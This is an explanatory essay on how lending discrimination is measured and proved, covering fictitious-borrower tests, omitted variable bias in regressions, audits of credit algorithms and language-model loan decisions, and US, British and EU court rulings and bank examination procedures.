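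Suppose a researcher sends the same enquiry to 2,000 loan officers. Half of them, chosen at random, receive it with a name common among White Americans, and the rest with a name common among Black Americans. If 65% of the first group and 59% of the second reply, the gap is six percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 10.2 points. A larger sample brings this estimate closer to the true effect, unlike in a regression with a missing factor.

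In-person tests are harder to control than written ones, because two testers can differ in confidence or manner even after careful training. If the White testers in a study happen to be more persuasive, persuasiveness becomes an omitted variable. Written tests avoid this problem, but a name can suggest social class as well as race. Part of the gap in replies could then be a response to class, which raises again the dispute over which beliefs associated with race should count as part of its effect.

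Dobbie and colleagues regard these tests as convincing evidence of discrimination, but note that they generally cannot separate prejudice from statistical discrimination. Both are direct discrimination, so a written test fits the legal question better than an outcome test, which misses statistical discrimination when the lender's guess is accurate.

The main weakness of these tests is that they usually stop before the lender decides on the loan. A fictitious person can ask about interest rates, but a mortgage application requires a real credit report, tax records and proof of employment. Knowingly giving a bank false information to obtain a loan is also a crime in the United States. Researchers therefore measure whether loan officers reply, how much information they give and whether they encourage the person to apply. A lender could answer everyone politely and still discriminate in that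 later decision.

Even so, the early stage matters, because a regression of denials misses people whom a lender discourages from applying. The size of the effect on real borrowers is less certain because, as Dobbie and colleagues point out, fictitious borrowers approach randomly chosen lenders, while real ones choose where to apply. If Black borrowers already avoid the least welcoming lenders, a random sample of lenders will overstate how often they face unwelcoming treatment.

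A test spread across a whole market also gives little evidence about any one bank. With the same reply rates but only 100 enquiries under each type of name, the 95% interval would extend about 13 points on either side of the six-point gap. A regulator investigating a single lender would need many more enquiries, and a lender that received hundreds of nearly identical messages might notice the test.

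## Does the problem disappear when an algorithm decides?

An auditor with access to a lender's software can run every real application through it twice, changing only the applicant's race. Because everything else in the file stays the same, the comparison cannot omit a legitimate factor. It shows whether the software responds to race as an input. Someone without access can't run this test, and can't easily send a bank thousands of fictitious mortgage applications instead. A model can also pass the test even if its other inputs reveal race indirectly.

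### Inside and outside audits

In the earlier example, the lender looks only at late payments, and an outside analyst without the payment records found a false penalty of six percentage points for group B. An auditor with the lender's model could change the group recorded in each file, find that no decision changed, and correctly report no direct discrimination. Lam's proposed method for building credit models includes a paired test of this kind, which scores each applicant once with their actual race and once with a default value.

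An outside auditor has less information about how an algorithm decides than about how loan officers do. The Boston researchers could ask lenders what they considered and then collect 38 more variables. An online lender's model may use thousands of proprietary variables and combine them in ways that an ordinary regression equation cannot reproduce. Even an auditor who obtained all the variables could find a false gap by fitting the wrong equation.

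Inside access also covers only what the software decides. If loan officers can overrule it, their decisions may depend on documents or conversations containing information the model didn't have. The auditor must then again guess about unrecorded factors, as with the last two percentage points of the racial gap in the confidential mortgage data.

Evidence on whether automation reduces discrimination is mixed, according to a review in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024). One study it cites looked at people who applied for both a car loan and a higher credit card limit in the same year. It found strong racial discrimination in car loans, which involve dealing with staff, and none in the card decisions, which tend to be automated. Using the same people is a good design because a hidden weakness in their finances should usually count against them in both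 markets. But another study found racial gaps in interest rates were about as large at online lenders as at other lenders.

### Models without race as an input

US lenders leave race out of their models because the law forbids them to use it. Such a model passes the paired test automatically, since there is no race field to change, but its other inputs may still contain much of the same information. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) added artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to real data on mortgage decisions, then trained a model on the biased decisions using only standard underwriting variables. The model reproduced the bias even though it had no data on ethnicity. Whether a particular lender's model would do the same depends on its data and design.

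A model can infer an applicant's group from a combination of inputs even if no single input reveals it. Suppose that in both group A and group B, half of applicants rent and half have a long credit history, so neither fact alone helps predict the group. But 80% of renters with long histories and 80% of homeowners with short ones belong to group B, compared with 20% of everyone else. A model that treats each combination separately could identify an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time. Economists call this triangulation. Hurlin and colleagues cite research on US mortgages in which machine learning widened the gap between the interest rates of White and Asian borrowers and those of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Triangulation is one possible reason.

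Omitted variable bias can also arise inside the lender's own model. Suppose 15% of group B's applicants would default, compared with 5% of group A's, for reasons the data do not record. Postcode has no effect of its own, but 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one postcode. If the groups are the same size, a model trained without data on group will predict a default rate six percentage points higher in that postcode (0.10 × 0.60) and give everyone who lives there a worse score.

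| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 5% | 15% |
| Average prediction of the model without group | 8.2% | 11.8% |

The model uses postcode as a partial substitute for group but still understates the risk of group B. An auditor could reasonably object to both errors, and correcting one can make the other worse. Lam proposes including race when training the model, so that postcode no longer absorbs its effect, and then scoring every applicant as if they were White. In this example, that would remove the postcode penalty, but it would also give everyone a predicted default rate of 5%, ten points too low for group B.

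A lender could instead remove any input that acts as a proxy for race, but "proxy" has several definitions. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes a narrow one, under which a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because it is correlated with the protected attribute. The postcode in the example meets this definition. Lam gives names, hair length and music preferences as real examples, and separates them from postcode and education, which may also affect creditworthiness directly. An auditor cannot tell the two kinds apart by changing one field at a time, because that does not show why a variable predicts default.

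### Fairness tests for credit scores

Auditors can also compare a model's results across groups without examining how it works. The simplest standard is statistical parity, which requires the model to classify the same share of each group as good risks. It has no controls, so it tests the raw gap. Conditional statistical parity requires equal shares only among applicants in the same risk class. Hurlin and colleagues suggest putting applicants with similar income, job tenure, marital status and credit history in the same class.

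The legitimate controls are therefore the factors that define the class. The auditor still has to choose them, even with every input in the model, and that choice carries the usual risks of omitted variable bias and included-variable bias. Controlling for marital status, for example, could cause included-variable bias, because US credit law makes it a protected attribute.

Hurlin and colleagues tested credit models for differences between men and women in a database of retail borrowers. When the models used gender, the tests rejected the hypothesis of fairness. Without gender, most models passed, but some highly flexible ones still failed. The researchers then looked for the variables responsible and neutralised them by giving every applicant the same value. Neutralising one variable was sometimes enough for a model to pass, with little loss of accuracy. The results also depended heavily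 on training settings, so a lender could change a model's result by retuning it on the same data.

### An audit of an online lender

Coots and colleagues had unusually good access to data from a large American online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. Software made every approval and pricing decision. They studied 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and had every variable that the platform used to estimate risk. They also had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. Lenders are not allowed to collect race or sex for such loans, so the platform estimated the probability of each applicant's race from their surname and address, and of their sex from their first name.

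Coots and colleagues decided against regressing decisions on group. Such a regression could overstate or understate discrimination if some variables were missing. If it included all of them, it would correctly show no direct effect of race or sex, since the platform used neither, but it would miss any harm caused by errors in the platform's risk estimates.

They instead compared each group's returns, which should be similar if pricing is accurate. They measured returns using the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent.

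| Borrowers | Average interest rate, including fees | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers on the platform paid higher interest rates than White borrowers, but not high enough to cover their higher losses. Women paid almost the same rates as men even though they defaulted less often, so they paid too much for their level of risk. The returns therefore point to a different conclusion from interest rates alone, which would suggest that the platform treated Black borrowers unfavourably and men and women about equally.

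Coots and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations for why the platform earned less from Black and male borrowers. These borrowers were riskier, and the platform deliberately sought higher returns on riskier loans, so it should have earned more from them. The same differences also appeared when the researchers estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. This suggests the differences didn't arise because Black and male borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers.

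The researchers traced the differences at least partly to miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates did not match actual ones. The platform withheld its risk score, so they built a substitute from the same variables, without race or sex. It significantly underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated defaults by women. The platform's interest rates appeared to reflect the same errors. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

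Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected these errors but barely improved its ability to rank borrowers by risk. The chance that it would give a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter rose only from 66.5% to 66.7%. A model that leaves out race can therefore be almost as accurate overall and still be wrong about a whole group. Coots and colleagues estimated that using the corrected model, which lenders could not legally do, would lower approval rates by about three percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points.

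The cause of the miscalibration is unknown. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in whether family or friends can help them through a bad month. If so, the platform's model itself omits a relevant variable, like the model in the postcode example.

The profit test covers only prices, so a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans accurately would pass. The estimates of race are also imperfect, and Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can make disparities look much smaller than they are. Their findings come from a single lender, although they cite other research showing similar errors in credit scores. The safest conclusion is that removing race and sex from a model does not guarantee that its prices reflect risk equally well for every group.

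### Loan files with race assigned at random

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to written instructions. Researchers can therefore give them a loan file, ask for a decision and repeat the request with a different race. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, did this with 1,000 real HMDA applications from 2022. They presented each one as coming from a Black and a White applicant, with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790, for a total of 6,000 requests. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge, then fitted this regression:

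decision = constant for each loan + *d* × Black + *b* × credit score + error

Here the decision is 1 for an approval, so a negative *d* is a penalty. The estimate was −0.085, so the model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was Black. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points for applicants with credit scores one standard deviation below average.

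An omitted borrower characteristic cannot explain these gaps. As in the written tests with fictitious borrowers, the groups differ only in race, because every application appears equally often with each race. The model also has no information about the applicant beyond the request, because the researchers started each one afresh, whereas a loan officer might have noticed something that HMDA does not record.

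Refusals can upset this balance. Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. But Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the requests describing a Black applicant, compared with nearly all of those describing a White one. The requests it answered may therefore no longer be comparable between the two groups, which makes its approval gap of 9.8 points less reliable.

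More recent experiments vary in how they signal race:

- Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They looked for details that changed decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason.
- Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage requests that differed only in the applicant's name.
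- Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put 40 names on each of 12 credit files and tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.
- Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They showed each one to four small open models with its own neighbourhood's data and with data from a mostly White neighbourhood nearby.

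| Study | Model | Signal of race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated race | Black approvals 8.5 points lower |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | Black approvals 1.3 points lower |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnicity | Minority approvals 6.0 points higher |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Name | Minority approvals 2.2 points higher |
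| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3 12B | Name | No gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current models | Name | No significant gap in approvals |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neighbourhood | Denials up to 20.6 points higher in minority areas |

The direction and size of the effect depend on the model, the files and the signal, so these results don't support a general claim that language models favour or penalise minority applicants. For the newest models, the best evidence is Vohra and Ravikiran's null result, but it comes from only 12 credit files. When they asked for ratings on a five-point scale, Black names scored 0.045 points higher in lending, though the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded any effect that a model stated as a reason, so their results are not a full account of how race affected decisions.

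The large gap that Agarwal and colleagues found may be larger than the gap among applicants in general, because real lenders had denied every application in their sample and Bowen and colleagues found larger racial gaps among weaker applicants. The two versions of a file also differed in the neighbourhood's income as well as its minority share. The researchers matched income to within 10%, so it could account for a small part of the gap. In experiments with names, a name can still suggest social class as well as race. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this overlap for the names they used in *AgentFairBench*, which supplied the 12 credit files.

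A result also applies only to the instructions the researchers tested. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its approval gap and reduced its interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Similar instructions did not consistently help the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, and sometimes made the gap larger. Tripathy and Buckmann found that rewording a request could create a bias against Black names in a model that had shown none, even when the new wording did not ask for biased decisions. A lender that changes its instructions after an audit should therefore repeat the audit.

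Tripathy and Buckmann also measured how much a Black name changed the model's internal calculations on average, then added as much as 40 times that change while the model processed a file. Doing this at some stages of processing reversed nearly all the decisions they were trying to change. The experiment shows that the model retains information about race that could affect a decision, but not that this information affects ordinary decisions, because no ordinary file would produce such a large change.

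A randomised audit can still recreate omitted variable bias by accident. In a separate hiring test, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and found that applications with Black names scored 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names scored 3.43. But the schedule that assigned names had given Black names weaker applications, which had also scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When the researchers gave every application the same number of names from each group, Black names scored 3.23 and White names 3.17.

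## Who has to show in court that a missing factor matters?

A court may have to decide whether a lender discriminated even when nobody has measured a factor that could explain the gap. In American law the person suing has to prove direct discrimination, but judges have disagreed about how much the defendant must do to show that the missing factor changed the result. How much the defendant must show can decide a case, because the lender usually holds the missing data.

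### From a gap to a finding

A regression is circumstantial evidence of discrimination, because the court has to infer the lender's reasons from the pattern of its decisions. An email in which a loan officer admits denying someone a loan because of race would be direct evidence.

American courts distinguish the burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence on a point, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court. The plaintiff must first present a prima facie case, which is enough evidence for a court to infer discrimination if the defendant offers no answer. The defendant must then produce evidence of a lawful reason, but does not have to prove it was the real one. The plaintiff keeps the burden of persuasion throughout and must show that discrimination is more likely than not.

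A plaintiff who accuses a whole organisation of direct discrimination must show that discrimination was its "standard operating procedure", a phrase from the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in an employment case, *Teamsters v. United States*. Showing that one loan officer was biased is not enough. Regression suits this kind of claim because it averages over many decisions.

Suppose a plaintiff's regression shows a six-point penalty for group B, and the lender answers that its officers also read payment records. The lender meets its burden of production if it supports that answer with evidence. But the answer addresses only one of the two conditions for omitted variable bias. It does not show that payment records differed between comparable applicants from the two groups.

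### The salary regressions in *Bazemore*

The leading decision on omitted variables is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). It concerned salaries at the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, a state agency that taught farming and home economics. Until August 1965, the agency had separate branches for Black and White staff and paid the Black staff less. Some of the pay gap remained after it merged the branches. Black employees sued in 1971, and the federal government joined them the next year.

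An agency official testified that salaries depended on education, tenure, job title and job performance. The government's expert controlled for the first three. The agency's expert later ran a similar regression and added a performance ranking.

| Year | Expert | Factors besides race | Annual pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Government's | Education, tenure, job title | $331 |
| 1975 | Government's | Education, tenure, job title | $395 |
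| 1975 | Agency's | Similar factors | $384 |
| 1975 | Agency's | Similar factors and performance ranking | $475 |

The government's estimates for 1974 and 1975 were statistically significant. Its estimate for 1981 was smaller and was not.

The trial court refused to accept the regressions as proof, and the Court of Appeals agreed, partly because the salaries still reflected discrimination from before 1972, when Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, first covered public employers. The appeals judges also thought a proper regression should include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level". They were particularly concerned about counties, which paid part of each salary and gave different raises.

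The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both reasons. An employer that continued an old pay gap after 1972 broke the law with every unequal paycheck. The justices also held that omitting a variable normally affects a regression's "probativeness, not its admissibility", so a court should consider the regression but give it less weight if the omission is serious. Plaintiffs do not have to prove discrimination with scientific certainty, so a regression that leaves out some measurable variables can still help them win. In a footnote, the justices added that some regressions may be "so incomplete as to be inadmissible as irrelevant".

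The justices also considered whether the missing factors could explain the gap. The government had presented evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed least to salaries. Without such a concentration, the justices could not see how differences between counties could explain a difference between races. This reasoning matches the formula for omitted variable bias, in which leaving out a factor biases the estimated racial gap only if that factor is correlated with race.

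Adding the performance rankings increased the gap, as would happen if Black employees had better rankings than White employees with similar jobs and experience. But a fifth of the data were missing once the agency's expert included the rankings, and this change in the sample might have caused the increase instead. The expert could not explain it.

The plaintiffs also identified 29 Black employees in 23 counties who earned less than White colleagues in the same county with comparable or lower positions and tenure. The agency's own regressions for 1971 and 1974 showed similar racial gaps. The justices criticised the agency for saying that many factors affected pay without trying to show that the gap disappeared once those factors were included. However, they did so in a footnote, and they sent the case back for the appeals court to weigh all the evidence. They never explicitly said that a defendant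 must run the longer regression.

### Courts that ask for the factor and courts that ask for proof

A year later, in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, a New York trial judge read *Bazemore* narrowly when he reconsidered a claim that a medical school underpaid its female doctors (Goettel, 1987). He had already admitted all but one of the plaintiffs' regressions, and he thought *Bazemore* did not require him to find them convincing. He mainly criticized them for not measuring the doctors' productivity. When the plaintiffs added data and variables that the university had suggested, the pay gap was only slightly more than two standard errors from zero, and only in some years. Apart from one plaintiff's testimony, they also had almost no evidence about individual doctors. Goettel again ruled for the university.

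The appeals court disagreed in 1988. It put the burden on a defendant to show that each factor it wanted included was relevant, and that including the factors would weaken the evidence of a pay gap.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of a manual for federal judges, cites this decision and others that placed more responsibility on the plaintiff.

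| Decision | Missing from the analysis | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Allen v. Seidman* (1989) | A factor the defendant raised | Doubted the objection because the defendant had not run a regression with the factor |
| *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996) | Performance | Left its relevance to be decided at trial |
| *Anderson v. Westinghouse* (2005) | A comparison of similarly situated workers | Upheld the exclusion of the regression |
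| *Bennett v. Nucor* (2011) | Experience and qualifications | Faulted the plaintiffs' expert |
| *Crawford v. Newport News Industrial* (2017) | Specific job classification | Excluded the expert's report |
| *Buchanan v. Tata* (2017) | Factors the defendant called non-discriminatory | Required the challenger to show that they made a difference |

These decisions conflict less than they appear to. An employer normally records each worker's job, so an expert who compares pay without accounting for it has left out something important and available. A doctor's productivity is harder to measure. In a 1983 case that the National Academies also cite, the court rejected an employer's complaint about omitted factors because the plaintiff had used all the information on the application form. The National Academies suggest that what a defendant must show could depend on what the parties exchanged before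 trial. A court could reasonably expect a plaintiff to include every major factor in the data the plaintiff received, and a defendant who names another factor to supply the numbers for it.

Evidence of how much a missing factor changes the pay gap can be decisive. The guide uses data on 1,715 employees from a sex discrimination case against the *New York Times*, which the parties settled in 1978. Men earned $10,979 more than women on average, but only $1,675 more after the regression controlled for years of experience. A defendant with a result like this has shown that experience accounts for about 85% of the gap, which is much stronger evidence than showing only that experience affects pay.

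The National Academies' guide advises that merely raising the possibility of a third factor will usually not defeat a statistical argument. It says the challenger normally has to show that the factor is relevant, for example that technological skill affects productivity in a case about older computer workers. That example includes only one of the two conditions for bias, because the older and younger workers would also have to differ in skill. The guide correctly mentions both conditions elsewhere.

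Omissions can also be deliberate. In *Loiseau v. Bozzuto's*, a 2025 case about race discrimination at a warehouse company, the plaintiffs' expert left out job tenure. He argued that discriminatory discipline and dismissals had shortened Black employees' tenure, which would make it a tainted control. The judge admitted his analysis and treated the omission as a matter of how much weight it deserved, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert Allowed to Testify Despite Not Considering Job Tenure* (2025). The ruling on admissibility was sensible, but the expert still needed evidence for his explanation. Running the regression with and without tenure would have shown how much the omission affected the results.

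### When courts accept an untested objection

A court may admit a regression as evidence and still not be persuaded by it. In *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases*, Hersch and Bullock (2014) analysed 78 published Title VII cases and found that regression evidence did not substantially improve plaintiffs' chances at trial. Plaintiffs were much less likely to win when the court accepted a common criticism of the regression, such as omitted variables or a small sample.

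Hersch and Bullock think that courts often accept these criticisms too readily. Their data cannot establish how often doing so changes the outcome, because a court may accept more criticisms when the rest of the plaintiff's evidence is weak. The strength of that evidence is then an omitted variable in the comparison of cases. Published cases may also differ from those that settle.

Their example of *EEOC v. Sears* is more persuasive because it shows what proof the court required. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused Sears of discriminating against women who wanted jobs selling on commission. Its regressions controlled for the job applied for, age, education and three kinds of experience. Sears objected that they omitted qualities such as assertiveness, friendliness and economic motivation, which an interviewer might notice but an application form would not record. The trial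 court accepted the objection in 1986, though it acknowledged that such qualities were hard to quantify. It did not require Sears to prove that men and women differed in these qualities, or to measure their effect on hiring.

Sears had also given applicants a "vigor" score, based partly on whether they had a low-pitched voice, swore often, or had boxed, wrestled or played football. The court found no credible evidence that this score had kept a woman out of a commission sales job. Even so, the questions show why a court should check a proposed control for included-variable bias before faulting a plaintiff for omitting it.

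### The Wells Fargo order

Courts have applied employment law's tests for direct and indirect discrimination to credit. A recent example is *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Eight Black and Hispanic plaintiffs sued the bank over its treatment of mortgage applications since 2018. They asked Judge James Donato to let them represent a group they expected to include at least 119,100 people, but he refused on 5 August 2025.

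The plaintiffs had narrowed their main classes to minority applicants whom software had approved but the bank had denied. The software was either an outside underwriting system or one of the bank's own models, depending on the type of loan. Narrowing the classes this way made the plaintiffs' case stronger than comparing all applicants would have, because these applicants had already passed an assessment of their creditworthiness.

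Amanda Kurzendoerfer, the plaintiffs' expert, fitted a regression of approvals that controlled for what she called "key underwriting factors". She found statistically significant gaps in favour of White applicants, overall and in the proposed classes. Donato's order does not give the size of the gaps or list the controls.

The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, did not substantially dispute the calculation. She argued that it could not show why the bank had denied each loan, and that someone had to read at least a sample of the files to see whether the applicants were comparable. The dispute was therefore about anything the files might contain rather than one named variable. Dietrich's study of bank examinations gives her some support, since information from loan files usually lowered the race estimate, but it does not show what the Wells Fargo files would reveal. Courchane also testified that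 an analyst will "almost always" find an average underwriting disparity for minorities. If so, a gap alone does little to distinguish Wells Fargo from other lenders, though discrimination could still explain the gap at many of them.

Donato allowed the regression by denying, for the purposes of the order, the bank's motion to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. Class certification failed because of a separate requirement called commonality, under which one answer must settle an important issue in every member's claim. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a statistical gap produced by managers' discretion does not meet this requirement. Wells Fargo's largest underwriting system contained 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes, and human underwriters made the final decisions. Donato concluded that the plaintiffs had found nothing to connect the reasons for hundreds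 of thousands of decisions.

In 2010, a judge in the same district had certified a class of Black and Hispanic borrowers, relying partly on statistical evidence about loan prices. Donato held that *Dukes* had superseded that ruling, and he cited three later mortgage cases in which courts had refused to certify a class or reversed an earlier certification.

### Why a residual gap did not identify a policy

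The plaintiffs relied almost entirely on indirect discrimination, which required them to identify a policy and show "robust causality", meaning that this policy and not something else produced the gap. They pointed out that the bank itself had been unable to identify the cause. The bank had also found three possible proxies for race in its credit scoring model: serious negative marks, the average number of months in the credit file and recent credit inquiries. Donato answered that the plaintiffs had to prove causation and the bank did not have to disprove it.

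His criticism of the evidence is sound, because a residual gap is poorly suited to proving this claim. Suppose a scoring model penalises recent inquiries, which are more common among minority applicants. A regression that controls for inquiries excludes the harm done by that rule from the gap it measures. The remaining gap must come from something else, such as an underwriter's discretion or an unrecorded weakness in the file. A regression without inquiries would include the harm but mix it with the effects of other omitted factors.

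The plaintiffs could have tested the scoring model more directly. The bank said each model took up two or three sheets of paper and a score could be calculated by hand. An expert with the applicants' data could recalculate every score without the three suspected proxies, then compare how many people from each group moved to a better risk class. This would isolate one policy's effect on scores. Linking the scores to denials would be harder, since underwriters could depart from the scores.

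The plaintiffs also argued that the bank discriminated directly by continuing to use a system it knew was harmful. Donato found that their statistics still did not establish commonality. He did not decide whether Wells Fargo had discriminated or rule on the bank's request for judgment without a trial. His order provided for trials of the plaintiffs' individual claims if the case continued.

If a court refuses to certify a class, the evidence can become much more expensive for each applicant. A regression that would have served 119,100 people costs about the same to prepare for one person, and an average gap between groups is weak evidence of whether the bank would have approved that person's loan.

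### When the burden shifts in Britain and the EU

British law can require a lender to prove its explanation as well as offer it. Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court could find discrimination if there were no other explanation. The court must then find for the claimant unless the defendant proves that it did not discriminate. In the United States, a defendant answering a prima facie case of direct discrimination does not have to prove this.

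A claimant needs more than a raw gap in lending outcomes to shift the burden of proof to the lender. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in protected attribute and a difference in treatment are not enough by themselves. A regression that controls for the main credit factors would be stronger evidence, but a court would still have to decide whether it was enough.

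A missing factor can matter at either step. Direct discrimination under the Act requires a comparison between people in materially similar circumstances. At the first step, a lender could argue that the regression does not establish the necessary facts because it compares people with different payment histories. If the court accepts the regression as sufficient, the lender has to prove its explanation at the second step, and merely stating that officers considered payment history would not be enough.

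The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that claimants must prove the initial facts. A postal worker had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company, and Royal Mail called none of the people who had rejected him to testify. The court held that the employment tribunal did not have to infer anything against the company from their absence. A British lender's silence therefore does not automatically make up for evidence missing from the claimant's case.

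EU directives on race and sex discrimination use a similar two-step rule that covers services available to the public. The EU's highest court had already shifted the burden of proof in *Danfoss* (1989), a case about a Danish employer whose staff could not understand how their pay was set. Men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's. The court held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency, a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees can require the employer to prove that the system does not discriminate. A secret credit model raises a similar problem, but *Danfoss* was about equal pay, and its rule does not automatically apply to loans.

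In *Meister* (2012), the same court declined to give rejected job applicants a general right to information about the successful candidate, but it allowed national courts to consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. Applied to lending, this approach would give lenders a reason to release data even without an absolute duty.

### Access to data and the cost of mistakes

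In American lawsuits, the parties can demand relevant data from each other before trial through a process called discovery. The National Academies encourage them to agree on a common database. They also recommend that anyone who offers data supply the files, definitions and computer programs, and make available staff who can explain how they compiled the data. The opposing expert should be able to reproduce all the statistical work. The judge in *Loiseau* required less for admissibility and did not insist on step-by-step instructions for replicating the analysis.

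Access to records can matter more than the formal burden of proof. In a hypothetical group of 100 lenders, each has an unexplained six-point gap. Sixty relied only on payment records, and 40 penalised group B. Three-quarters of each of these two sets of lenders kept usable records. In this example, a regression that includes the records correctly identifies the reason for the gap.

| Rule | False findings of discrimination | Missed discrimination |
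|---|---|---|
| The gap alone is enough | 60 | 0 |
| Plaintiff must rule out payment history without seeing the records | 0 | 40 |
| Plaintiff must rule it out after seeing any records | 0 | 10 |
| Lender must prove that payment history explains the gap | 15 | 0 |

Once the parties can use the records, the burden of proof decides only the cases of the 25 lenders that did not keep them. Fifteen of those lenders did not discriminate and ten did. If a false finding of discrimination is as harmful as a missed case, putting the burden on the plaintiff does less harm in this example. Putting it on the lender does less harm if a missed case is twice as harmful as a false finding.

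More generally, a finding of discrimination has the lower expected harm when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the probability that the lender discriminated, *M* is the harm of missing it and *F* is the harm of a false finding. Equal harms give the ordinary civil standard of more than 50%. If *M* is twice *F*, the threshold falls to one-third. Courts do not openly vary the standard in this way, but a rule about who must explain missing data can have a similar effect.

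A false finding of discrimination can cost a lender money and damage its reputation. The lender may also drop a rule that accurately predicts default, which would leave some borrowers with loans they cannot repay. When a court misses discrimination, qualified applicants lose credit and the lender has little reason to change. A lender can pay an expert to defend its decisions, but most of those applicants would never know they had a claim.

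The burden of proof also affects which records lenders keep, because a lender that wins whenever data are missing has less reason to keep them. The lender knows which factors its officers used, while an outsider has to guess. These are good reasons to make a lender produce the data behind any explanation it offers and show how much of the gap that explanation removes.

Some explanations for a lending decision, such as a failed property inspection, will not fit in a regression. For these, the two sides could agree on a random sample of files and have reviewers apply the written lending policy without knowing the applicants' race or the bank's decision. Hersch and Bullock propose that courts appoint economists to review the parties' statistical evidence before a judge or jury sees it, with both sides sharing the cost. A court-appointed economist could also choose the sample of files, so that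 neither side could select only those that helped its case.

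## What do regulators do with a gap that regression cannot explain?

Bank examiners, unlike most outside researchers, can open the loan files and ask a lender why it treated two applicants differently. Five federal agencies set out a shared method in the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*. Examiners screen the bank's data, fit a regression if the bank lends enough, compare similar applications by hand, and ask the bank to explain any differences. Each step can reveal an unrecorded factor. But since 2025 the CFPB has ruled out bias cases based only on statistics, and in 2026 it removed the effects test from its main rule on credit discrimination.

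### Screening and modelling

Examiners first look for signs of possible discrimination. For example, they compare denial rates between neighbourhoods with many and few minority residents, and check whether a group's share of applicants is far below its share of the local population. The second check can point to people the bank discouraged from applying, who would be missing from any regression of denials. Neither check controls for creditworthiness, so examiners can use a gap at this stage only to decide where to look. They also compare a sample of the bank's HMDA records with its loan files, since errors in the recorded factors can bias a regression too.

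If the bank has a large mortgage business or uses credit scoring, its regulator may then use regression, following the regulator's own specialised procedures. In the OCC examinations that Dietrich studied, examiners drew the variables from the bank's policy and its underwriters. Examiners can find a factor this way that HMDA data omit but the bank's policy mentions, such as a minimum time in a job, but they will miss an unwritten habit that no underwriter admits to.

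When examiners analyse interest rates and fees, they consider only factors that the bank uses in pricing and that they judge legitimate. This restriction reduces the risk of included-variable bias if their judgement is sound.

### Comparing similar files

For a file review, examiners sample denied applicants from the group that may have faced discrimination and approved applicants from the comparison group. At a bank with more than 150 such denials and 250 such approvals, they read 75 to 150 denied files and 100 to 300 approved ones. If there are fewer than five denials or 20 approvals, they normally skip the comparison.

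Examiners concentrate on marginal applicants, who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because loan officers have the most discretion over them. For each reason for denial, they find the denied minority applicant who came closest to qualifying. They then look for White applicants whom the bank approved even though they were no better qualified in that respect. Suppose the strongest minority applicant denied for high debts had a debt-to-income ratio of 44%. If the bank approved a White applicant with a ratio of 46%, examiners would record an "overlap" for the bank to explain.

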